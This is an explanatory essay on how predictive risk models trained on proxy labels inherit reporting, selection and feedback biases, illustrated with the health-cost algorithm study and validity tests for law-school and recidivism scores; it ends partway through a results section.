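# Predicting an outcome that cannot be measured: proxy outcomes, reporting bias, selection bias and feedback loops

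## What a model learns when its true outcome cannot be measured

A predictive model uses past cases to estimate how likely an event is in a new one. Hospitals use such models to pick patients for extra care, courts to help decide whom to release before trial, and child welfare agencies to screen calls to a hotline. Often the institution's data don't record the event it cares about. A hospital that wants to know who is ill has bills and diagnoses, and a court that wants to know who will offend has arrest records. Developers train the model on these records, so it learns to predict what gets recorded. Whether it also predicts illness or offending depends more on how clinics and police produce the records than on the algorithm.

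### Inputs, labels and risk scores

Most of these models are built with supervised learning. The developer gathers past cases, each with a set of inputs X, such as age or earlier diagnoses, and a label, which is the value to predict. The label is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A fitting procedure looks for the function of the inputs that best matches the labels. For a new case, the function returns a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the label is 1. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write the true risk as R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X) and describe the usual next step, which is to set a threshold t. People with scores above t receive the intervention, such as extra care, an inspection or detention.

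The threshold may come from a budget or from how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ovarian tumours. Surgeons who perform advanced surgery whenever the estimated probability of malignancy reaches 10% accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

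That reading of the 10% holds only if the scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated when predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the cases with a score of 10% should have the event, and likewise at every other score. Discrimination is a separate property, the tendency of cases with the event to get higher scores than cases without it. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every cancer probability by 100 would leave discrimination unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. Because analysts calculate the observed frequencies from labels, a model can be perfectly calibrated to the labels and still be badly wrong about the events.

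### The target and its stand-in

The target outcome, Y*, is what the decision-maker cares about but cannot see in the data. The proxy outcome, Y, is the recorded variable that takes its place and usually supplies the label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this notation in *Ground(less) Truth* and give typical examples, such as loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and a supervisor's reviews as a proxy for job performance.

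Some targets cannot be measured at all, while others are only expensive or slow to measure. Liu and colleagues put true criminal behaviour in the first group, since no file lists every offence. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses a survey that records whether respondents have been diagnosed with diabetes. Testing would show who actually has the disease, but testing everyone would defeat the purpose of a model meant to choose whom to test. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the use of proxies at Meta, mentions outcomes that take 60 days to mature and others that need slow human review. A team can pay to measure an expensive target on a small random sample and check the proxy against it, but if nobody can observe the target, the team has to argue from assumptions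 about how the records arise.

A measurement model is a set of assumptions about how the target produces the recorded proxy, including the error rates. Guerdan and colleagues argue that every predictive model contains one, usually unstated. Training directly on the proxy amounts to assuming that the target and the proxy are equal (Y* = Y). They reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with algorithmic help and found that 66 relied on this assumption.

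How much harm the assumption does depends on whether the measurement error is random or systematic. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the difference with height. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, the small random errors go in both directions, and the average approaches the true height. Heights on dating profiles contain a systematic error, because men and women both overstate theirs, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles does not remove it. Label bias is a systematic difference between the label and the target outcome. Mikhaeil and colleagues show that in linear regression, a fit to the proxy gives, in expectation, the same coefficients as a fit to the target if the measurement error is uncorrelated with the inputs and with the target. If the measurement error is correlated with an input, the predictions have an error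 that varies with that input.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the target and still be too high or too low. In two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe in detail, Meta's teams rejected every candidate proxy.

When the only error in recording a yes-or-no outcome is that some events are missed, the errors are all in the same direction, unlike those of the ruler. The recorded rate therefore falls below the true rate even when events are missed at random.

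### From event to record and back again

An event becomes a record only if somebody notices and reports it and an institution enters it in a file. A developer builds a training set by selecting cases from the file and attaching inputs to each. The fitted model makes a prediction from the inputs of a new case, and an official sees the prediction and makes a decision. The consequences of that decision, such as a treatment, an inspection or an arrest, leave new records, which the developer may later use to retrain the model.

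Error can enter this chain at four points. The first is the choice of proxy, before anyone records anything. An institution may choose to measure something different from what it cares about, as when a health system uses spending to stand for illness. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, call this a construct gap. The second is unequal reporting, which happens between the event and its record. Even when the proxy is the right kind of thing to measure, people or instruments miss more of it in some groups than in others. Li and colleagues cite the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, which missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

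Selection determines which records enter the training set. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so its training data include only the people it approved. Feedback occurs when decisions based on a model's predictions affect the records used to train it next. If an agency sends inspectors where the scores are high, the inspectors will find violations there, and the next training set will include them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) finds that such loops can perpetuate or reinforce a bias, and that some reduce it.

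One label can have several of these problems at once. A firm that predicts ability from past promotions is using a proxy that differs from ability and also reflects its managers' preferences. The firm has promotion records only for the people it hired.

### Two groups with the same risk

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group experience the event, so the true rate is 20% in both. The institution records 80% of the events in group A and 40% of those in group B, and it never records an event that did not happen.

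| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Records if reporting is 80% in A and 40% in B | 160 (16%) | 80 (8%) |
| Records if reporting is 60% in both | 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |

Assume for simplicity that the inputs carry no useful information apart from group membership. A model perfectly calibrated to the records then gives everyone in group A a score of 16% and everyone in group B a score of 8%. At a threshold of 10% it flags all of group A and nobody in group B, where 200 people go without whatever the flag would have brought them. Scores equal to the true risk would have put both groups over the line. With no false records, the recorded risk is the true risk multiplied by the reporting rate:

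P(Y = 1 | X) = reporting rate(X) × P(Y* = 1 | X)

The true risks are equal, so the whole difference between 16% and 8% comes from reporting.

With 60% reporting in both groups, the predicted rates are too low, but the comparison between the groups is right. The error doesn't affect who is selected by a programme that fills a fixed number of places from the highest score down, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order. But a programme with a fixed threshold of 15% would miss everybody, because both groups score 12%. Equal reporting preserves the ratio between the groups' rates but not the difference. Groups with true rates of 20% and 40% would appear in the records at 12% and 24%, which keeps the ratio at one to two but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12.

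Li and colleagues use the term label bias only when the mismatch between the label and the truth differs between groups. The 80/40 case meets this definition because the label is correct for 960 people in group A and 880 in group B. The 60/60 case does not, because the label is correct for 920 people in each group. Li and colleagues add that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. The 80/40 case produces 160 records in group A and 80 in group B, but so would 80% reporting in both groups if group B really had half as many events, in which case the model would rank the groups correctly. Telling these two possibilities apart requires evidence from outside the data.

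### Why more records do not help

Collecting more data with the same reporting narrows the interval around the recorded rate but does not bring that rate closer to the true one. With 1,000 people in group B, the usual 95% interval around the recorded rate of 8% runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. With a million people, it runs from 7.95% to 8.05%. The true rate is 14 standard errors from the recorded rate in the small sample and more than 400 in the large one. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, derives the same pattern for surveys. If willingness to respond is correlated with the answer, and both that correlation and the share of the population sampled stay fixed, the error in a close race, measured in standard errors, grows roughly with the square root of the sample size.

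Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, caught this happening on a large scale. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. By May 2021 it overstated first-dose uptake among American adults by 17 percentage points against the official count, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 was off by 4.2. For April they calculate that the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. The error in a sample average, they show, is the product of three quantities:

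error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it, N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the spread of the answers. The middle term reaches zero when the survey covers everybody, but covering everybody does not remove the error caused by missing events. In the two-group example, the file already contains all 2,000 people and the error remains.

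Adding labels can even widen a model's accuracy gap between groups on the true outcome while the gap on the recorded labels shrinks. Li and colleagues tested this with census data in which the label was an income above $50,000, a level that about a third of the men and a tenth of the women had reached. To stand in for the true outcome, they switched some of the women's labels from 0 to 1 until the two rates matched. An algorithm designed to reduce unfairness then chose which cases to label, one at a time, from 10 up to 200. The model predicted the original income labels more accurately for women than for men, but predicted the altered labels less accurately for women. As more cases were labelled, the first difference shrank and the second grew. Because the altered labels were simulated, the size of the effect is weak evidence about any real labour market. The researchers found a similar reversal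 in a test on tweets, using deliberately biased human labels for offensive language.

### Why a test on the records cannot reveal the error

Developers normally check a model on held-out cases, which they set aside before training. Those cases went through the same recording process as the rest, so they contain the same omissions and can badly mislead. The two-group example shows this by comparing a model that matches the records, with scores of 16% and 8%, to one that gives everybody the true risk of 20%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better. The AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random case with the event has a higher score than a random case without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination.

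| | Scores of 16% and 8% | Scores of 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the records | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| Brier score against the true events | 0.168 | 0.160 |
| AUROC against the records | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| AUROC against the true events | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When tested against the records, the model with the true risks scores worse on both measures. The other model appears to tell people apart only because it detects where the institution keeps better records. A more carefully chosen metric would not have fixed the test. The Brier score is a proper measure, meaning that no model can beat the correct probabilities in expectation. On held-out records, the correct probabilities are the ones that match the records, so a proper measure will favour the model that reproduces the records' gaps. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) accordingly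 describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child welfare screening. People using the test imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then consider what would still be worrying. In the two-group example, this model would identify all 240 people with a recorded event but miss 40 people in group A and 120 in group B whose events were not recorded.

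### Five sources of target variable bias

Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for systematic differences between the outcome experts care about and the one recorded in the data. They identify five sources of this bias, which divide the steps from event to record a little differently.

| Source in Guerdan and colleagues | What goes wrong | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
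| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target | Choice of proxy; unequal reporting |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through | Selection |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people, who are now over- or under-represented | Selection |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the earlier decision and the outcome | Selection; effects of decisions |
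| Intervention effects | The decision itself changed the outcome | Feedback, once a model's scores guide the decision |

Outcome measurement error can arise in any prediction task. The other four arise only when a decision affects the outcome or whether anyone sees it, so they apply to bail or medical treatment but not to estimating the nutrients in a meal. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measurement error. The first depends only on whether the event happened, as in the example with 60% reporting everywhere. The second also depends on a person's characteristics, as in the example with 80% and 40% reporting.

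Intervention effects are the hardest to place in the four-part scheme, because they can be present before a model exists. If doctors have long given extra treatment to the patients who worried them most, and the treatment worked, those patients look safe in the historical data, and a model will score them as low risk. The effect becomes feedback when the model's scores begin to influence treatment. Guerdan and colleagues omit this later stage from their framework, which covers a single pass from past decisions to a trained model, but they note that feedback loops matter where decisions repeat.

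## Choosing the outcome to predict

A developer whose data lack the target outcome has to choose a proxy for it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, treat this choice as part of problem formulation, the work of turning a vague aim into something a model can predict. An employer, they note, may have a second outcome available that serves the business at least as well as the first and does less harm to a protected group. A developer can look for such alternatives in a fixed order:

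1. State the decision that the scores will inform and what the institution hopes to achieve by it.
2. Name the target outcome in words, before opening the data.
3. List every recorded variable that could serve as the label.
4. For each candidate, ask what moves it besides the target.
5. Train one model per candidate, with the same inputs, cases and fitting method.
6. Compare the people whom each model selects.

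### From the decision to a list of candidates

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, recommends much of this procedure. Its walk-through of the first two steps consists mostly of conversations between an analyst and a hospital team. The analyst asks what the team's "risk engine" predicts, and the team answers that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material states that the engine predicts a patient's medical costs over the next year. The analyst then asks how the team uses the scores and learns that they determine who gets extra care. The target is therefore health needs for which extra care can make a difference.

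The decision also determines which errors matter most. Emergency departments in the United States sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. A first assessment takes few resources, so a department would rather assess someone who turns out to be fine than leave a critical patient waiting. The *Playbook* describes work at one medical center where emergency physicians and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then helped translate the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records. Judged against this list, the index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The trade-off is different in a programme with few places, because giving a place to someone who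 doesn't need it takes it away from someone who does.

There are usually more outcomes to choose from than it first seems. For example, a lender that wants to predict default has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default, and each choice gives a different label. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) uses this example and adds that some decisions depend on a combination of several outcomes.

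The fourth step requires knowing how the institution works. The five examples below come from a longer table in the *Playbook*, which credits them to Mullainathan and Obermeyer.

| Decision | Target outcome | Proxy outcome | What else moves the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs and benefit from the programme | Total cost of care | Health systems spend less on Black patients with the same need |
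| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | Nurse-rated urgency and expected resource use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
| Where to discharge a patient | Inability to live at home without help | A score for physical mobility | The same mobility score has a larger impact on people who lack income |
| Clinic scheduling | Missing an appointment by choice | Missing an appointment for any reason | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
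| Targeting preventive care | New onset of a disease | A diagnosis code in a bill to an insurer | Physician quality, billing practices and insurance |

The last column lists reasons to suspect a proxy, but measuring the size of the distortion requires data. A proxy that fails for one decision can be right for another. A clinic that only wants to know how many appointment slots will go empty can use every missed appointment as its label, whatever the reason. If it uses the same predictions to move patients who are likely to miss appointments to the back of the queue, it will penalise people who have no car.

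Training a model on each candidate label shows how much the choice matters. If the models all pick nearly the same people, the developer can use the label that is easiest to collect. If they pick different people, the developer has to choose using the reasons from the fourth step, because the disagreement doesn't show which label is closest to the target.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known application of this kind of comparison. It studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers rarely get access to the details of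 such products, but this study had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm scored each patient once a year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was total medical spending in the following year.

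The researchers tested the scores for calibration by race, which requires that Black and White patients with the same score R have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

An audit that looked only at the next year's costs would have found almost no racial bias in the algorithm. At the median score, Black patients' costs that year were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

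Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that such differences correspond to 7.6% and 30% higher mortality, respectively.

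Comparing selection rates would also have been misleading, because Black patients were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample's yearly records and 17.7% of the group above the 97th percentile, so without that difference in health in view, they might have seemed to be getting more than their share.

### How the spending gap became a health gap

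The health system spent more on average on Black patients in the sample than on White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. When the comparison also accounts for which conditions patients have, the gap is $1,144.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects a model of cost. Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's yearly costs. A Black patient who costs $1,801 less than an equally sick White patient would then need about one more condition to get the same predicted cost. Real costs don't rise by a fixed amount per condition, and $1,801 is an average over all patients, but the same mechanism produces the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions. If a model predicts spending accurately, it will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient, because the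 health system will spend less on the Black patient.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the model could still predict the lower spending from the claims data. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other causes. Poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, because of distance, transport, and the demands of work and children. Race can also affect care directly, through what doctors assume about patients and how far patients trust doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data cannot separate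 the two causes, but cost is a poor label for need in either case.

The researchers ran a simulation to express the health gap in programme places. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would go to Black patients instead of White patients. This figure describes the size of the disparity. It does not predict what a better model would achieve, because the swaps use the patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which no model would know in advance.

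### The label experiment

To find out what a usable model could achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three of their own on a random two-thirds of the hospital's data. The models used the same method, again without race as an input, and differed only in their label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers tested all three on the remaining third. For the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, the table shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black.

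| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new top group accounted for 4.4 percentage points less of total costs and 4.3 points more of chronic conditions. The avoidable-costs column is relevant to a hospital mainly concerned with emergencies. On that measure, the total-cost model was barely better than the chronic-condition model, and a model trained directly on avoidable costs beat both. The standard errors on the Black shares are 0.3 points, so the differences between them are not due to chance.

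The 14.1% in this table is lower than the commercial algorithm's 17.7% because the two figures come from different models. The vendor trained its algorithm on national data, while the experimental cost model was trained on data from this one hospital. The fair comparison for the effect of the label is therefore between 14.1% and 26.7%.

Doctors see the patient as well as the score, but their choices changed the share of Black patients enrolled far less than a change of label would have. Actual enrolment, which covered 1.3% of the yearly records, was 19.2% Black. To estimate the doctors' effect, the researchers simulated random enrolment within each percentile of the score, at the rates at which patients had really joined. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, which was not significantly different (P = 0.83). If the hospital had kept the same number of places in each percentile but given them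 to the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions, the enrolled group would have been 26.9% Black. Ignoring the commercial score and enrolling by predicted conditions alone would have raised the share to 29.2%. The simulations leave out administrative rules that affected real enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended, so they don't isolate the doctors' judgement perfectly.

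### The case for predicting cost

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every patient, in the same units and with few gaps. Saving money is also one of the programme's aims, and patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most from it. The vendor was following industry practice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies have built similar tools.

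Even if we accept this argument, it supports a narrower label than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants savings should therefore predict the costs that the programme can avoid. In the experiment, using that label also raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

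Cost had seemed a sound proxy for illness because sicker people generally cost more to treat. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, and that the model would have been approved. That is plausible if the check covered the whole population. The test that exposed the problem also used conventional statistics, but it compared groups using a measure of illness.

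The *Playbook* turns this test into a graph that any organisation can draw. The analyst ranks patients by score and sorts them into bins, such as percentiles. The analyst then plots each group's average on the best available measure of the target in each bin, with 95% confidence intervals. If the lines for two groups lie apart, patients with the same score have different needs, on average, depending on their group. The analyst can repeat the graph with other measures of the target, because the result depends on how good the measure is.

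The number of recorded chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient gets a diagnosis only after seeing a doctor. The barriers that lower spending can therefore also lower the count of conditions. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in White patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than one condition. The gap would be smaller if doctors recorded Black patients' conditions more thoroughly, but the blood tests make that explanation unlikely. Laboratory values are incomplete too, since they exist only for people who had the test. The finding is persuasive because several measures with different weaknesses all showed a difference in the same direction.

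The weakness matters more when the same measure becomes the label. A model trained on diagnosed conditions will tend to give low scores to people who rarely see a doctor, however ill they are. The *Playbook* describes a partner organisation that faced this problem with diabetes. Training on all patients would have treated those without a blood sugar test as if their blood sugar were low. The partner instead trained its model only on tested patients, used it to score the untested ones, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. In early results, the model disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in lower-income neighbourhoods. The kits would also show whether the predictions are accurate for untested patients, who may differ from the tested patients used for training.

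The patients with the greatest need may not be the ones whom the programme would help most, and these are its ideal candidates because its purpose is to improve health. Health systems assume that the two groups are the same, because estimating the benefit to each patient is a much harder problem of cause and effect. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption openly. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of a hospital stay next year, which the programme would lower to 55%, and another has a 30% chance, which it would lower to 15%. A perfect model of need would rank the first patient higher, but the programme would prevent 5 stays for every 100 people enrolled like the first and 15 for every 100 like the second. The label experiment measured who was ill and expensive, not whom the programme helped, so it cannot show which label would find patients like the second.

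Some remedies keep the label and constrain the fitting procedure so that the model's scores or decisions satisfy a formal definition of fairness. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular constraints of this kind often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. In the cost case, a constraint would also have had to define fairness in terms of some outcome, and the model was already close to fair when that outcome was cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same health data and changes the model's inputs instead.

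### What vendors and regulators have changed

Before their 2019 paper appeared, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the vendor with their results, and it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper presents this as a first step, and adding the improvements to the product as a goal for a later round of development.

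The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a 2019 letter, which FOX 5 NY quoted in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, sold Impact Pro. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the state wanted Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study's claims.

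Researchers have since tried to choose labels using less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model learns the labels of each group. The researchers compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, using 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), with equal numbers of Black and White patients. They report that a sample of this size is enough to pick the least biased of the three. This could save a team from labelling a whole dataset several times, but the team would still need to know how the records are produced.

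Federal rules in the United States moved towards more scrutiny, then partly back. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health providers and other covered organisations to discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

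The duty to identify tools thus depends on their inputs, but the cost algorithm's problem was its label. A hospital might have had to list the algorithm because it used age and sex, but a search for tools that use race would have missed it. The general ban applies whatever a tool's inputs are.

Organisations had to comply with the duty by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology reported that by then HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and begun a large reorganisation, which left its enforcement plans unclear. After a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination. The announcement does not mention decision tools.

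A second set of rules dealt with disclosure. From January 2025, federally certified health record software had to give its users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it supplied, including the tool's intended use, training data, validation and known limits (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A hospital that compared the intended use with the training data might have noticed that a tool meant to find sick patients was predicting their medical bills. On 26 October 2026 HHS finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that eliminates these disclosures. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) calls them AI model cards. One stated aim of the rule is to reduce the burden on developers and providers (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Most of it takes effect in late December 2026,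 and some amendments follow on 1 January 2027.

HHS also changed how it determines whether organisations it funds discriminate. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act that drops the disparate impact test. A practice has a disparate impact if it appears to treat everyone alike but burdens one group more than others. The test suits label bias well because a developer who predicts cost and leaves out race may not intend to discriminate, and the harm appears only in the results.

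Hospitals can still run an audit without the vendor's help. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an article by researchers who worked on the cost study, points out that the test needs only the scores and some data on the target, broken down by group, so the vendor can keep its model secret. With fewer mandatory disclosures, more of the auditing falls to the organisations that buy the tools.

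### Pain and engagement as labels

In the cost case, the better label came from the medical record, while for knee pain it came from the patients. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and a model trained on these grades learns to reproduce their judgments. Beer, in *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, notes that the scale dates from the 1950s and was based on White British men. The *Playbook* warns that radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups.

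Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays, rather than radiologists' grades. Its predictions accounted for much more of the difference in pain between Black patients and others than the radiologists' grades did. This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful disease that the grades leave out. If the decision is whether to operate to relieve pain, reported pain is closer to the target than a radiologist's grade, although it is more subjective and people may describe the same pain differently.

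Social media companies face a similar choice when they rank posts. They can easily record every user's clicks, likes and replies and use this engagement as a proxy for the value that people get from a post, but people also reply to posts that make them angry. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of users to compare the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for them with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The study also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. That ranking contained less angry and partisan material, but it may have favoured posts from the user's own political side, so stated preferences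 may also be an imperfect proxy for value.

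## Testing whether the proxy stands for the target

A developer who has chosen a label still has to check it. If nobody can observe the target outcome, the developer can only check indirectly, by examining how the proxy relates to other measures and how far a conclusion would change if the proxy were wrong. A team that can measure the target on even a few hundred cases can learn much more.

### Construct, convergent and discriminant validity

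In social science, a construct is a quantity that can't be observed directly, such as teaching ability. A measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the construct and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS equates reoffending with a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest.

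A proxy has convergent validity if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score from a model based on her pupils' test results, although her principal, her colleagues and the pupils' parents all rated her highly. Such a conflict is a reason to investigate, though it does not show which measure is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measures have different weaknesses. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but those scores have the same defect.

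Discriminant validity means that a measure does not track other constructs more closely than it should. A measure of socioeconomic status should correlate somewhat with gender, because women earn less on average. If it correlated perfectly with gender, it would probably be measuring gender instead.

A proxy can correlate highly with the target and still misrepresent how risk differs between groups. In the two-group example, the correlation between record and event is 0.74 whether 80% of events are reported in one group and 40% in the other, or 60% in both. Record and event agree for 92% of people in either case. The groups have equal risk, but their recorded rates are equal only when reporting is 60% in both. The overall correlation misses this difference because it depends on how many events are missing in total, regardless of which group they come from.

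### Coston's falsification test

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test that does not require the target. The test asks whether a score predicts an acceptable stand-in for the target better than it predicts something it has no business predicting. It has five steps:

1. Name at least one permissible outcome, which is a reasonable proxy for the target, and one impermissible outcome. For law-school admissions, first-year grades are permissible and race is impermissible.
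2. On a random set of held-out cases, calibrate the score to each outcome separately. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts the score into a probability of the outcome.
3. On the remaining cases, compute the loss for each case and each outcome. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61.
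4. For each case, subtract the permissible loss from the impermissible loss, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this without assuming that they follow a bell curve. If there are several permissible outcomes, rank all the losses within each case and test whether the impermissible one tends to rank among the worst.
5. Correct for repeated tests, since testing many models or outcomes makes a false pass more likely. Holm's method orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests and a 5% error rate, it compares them with 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 in turn, and stops at the first that is too large.

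A valid score may predict race to some extent. For example, if unequal schooling has left some groups less prepared for law school, a score that measures preparation well will correlate with race. The test therefore compares outcomes, and Coston counts the correlation with race as a problem only if the score predicts race at least as well as it predicts the permissible outcomes.

### Results for law-school admissions and recidivism

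Coston tried the method on records of law-school applicants, 93% of whom were white. A simple model used test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Its score correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22), overall grades (0.27) or passing the bar exam (0.29). The score's correlation with gender was close to zero.

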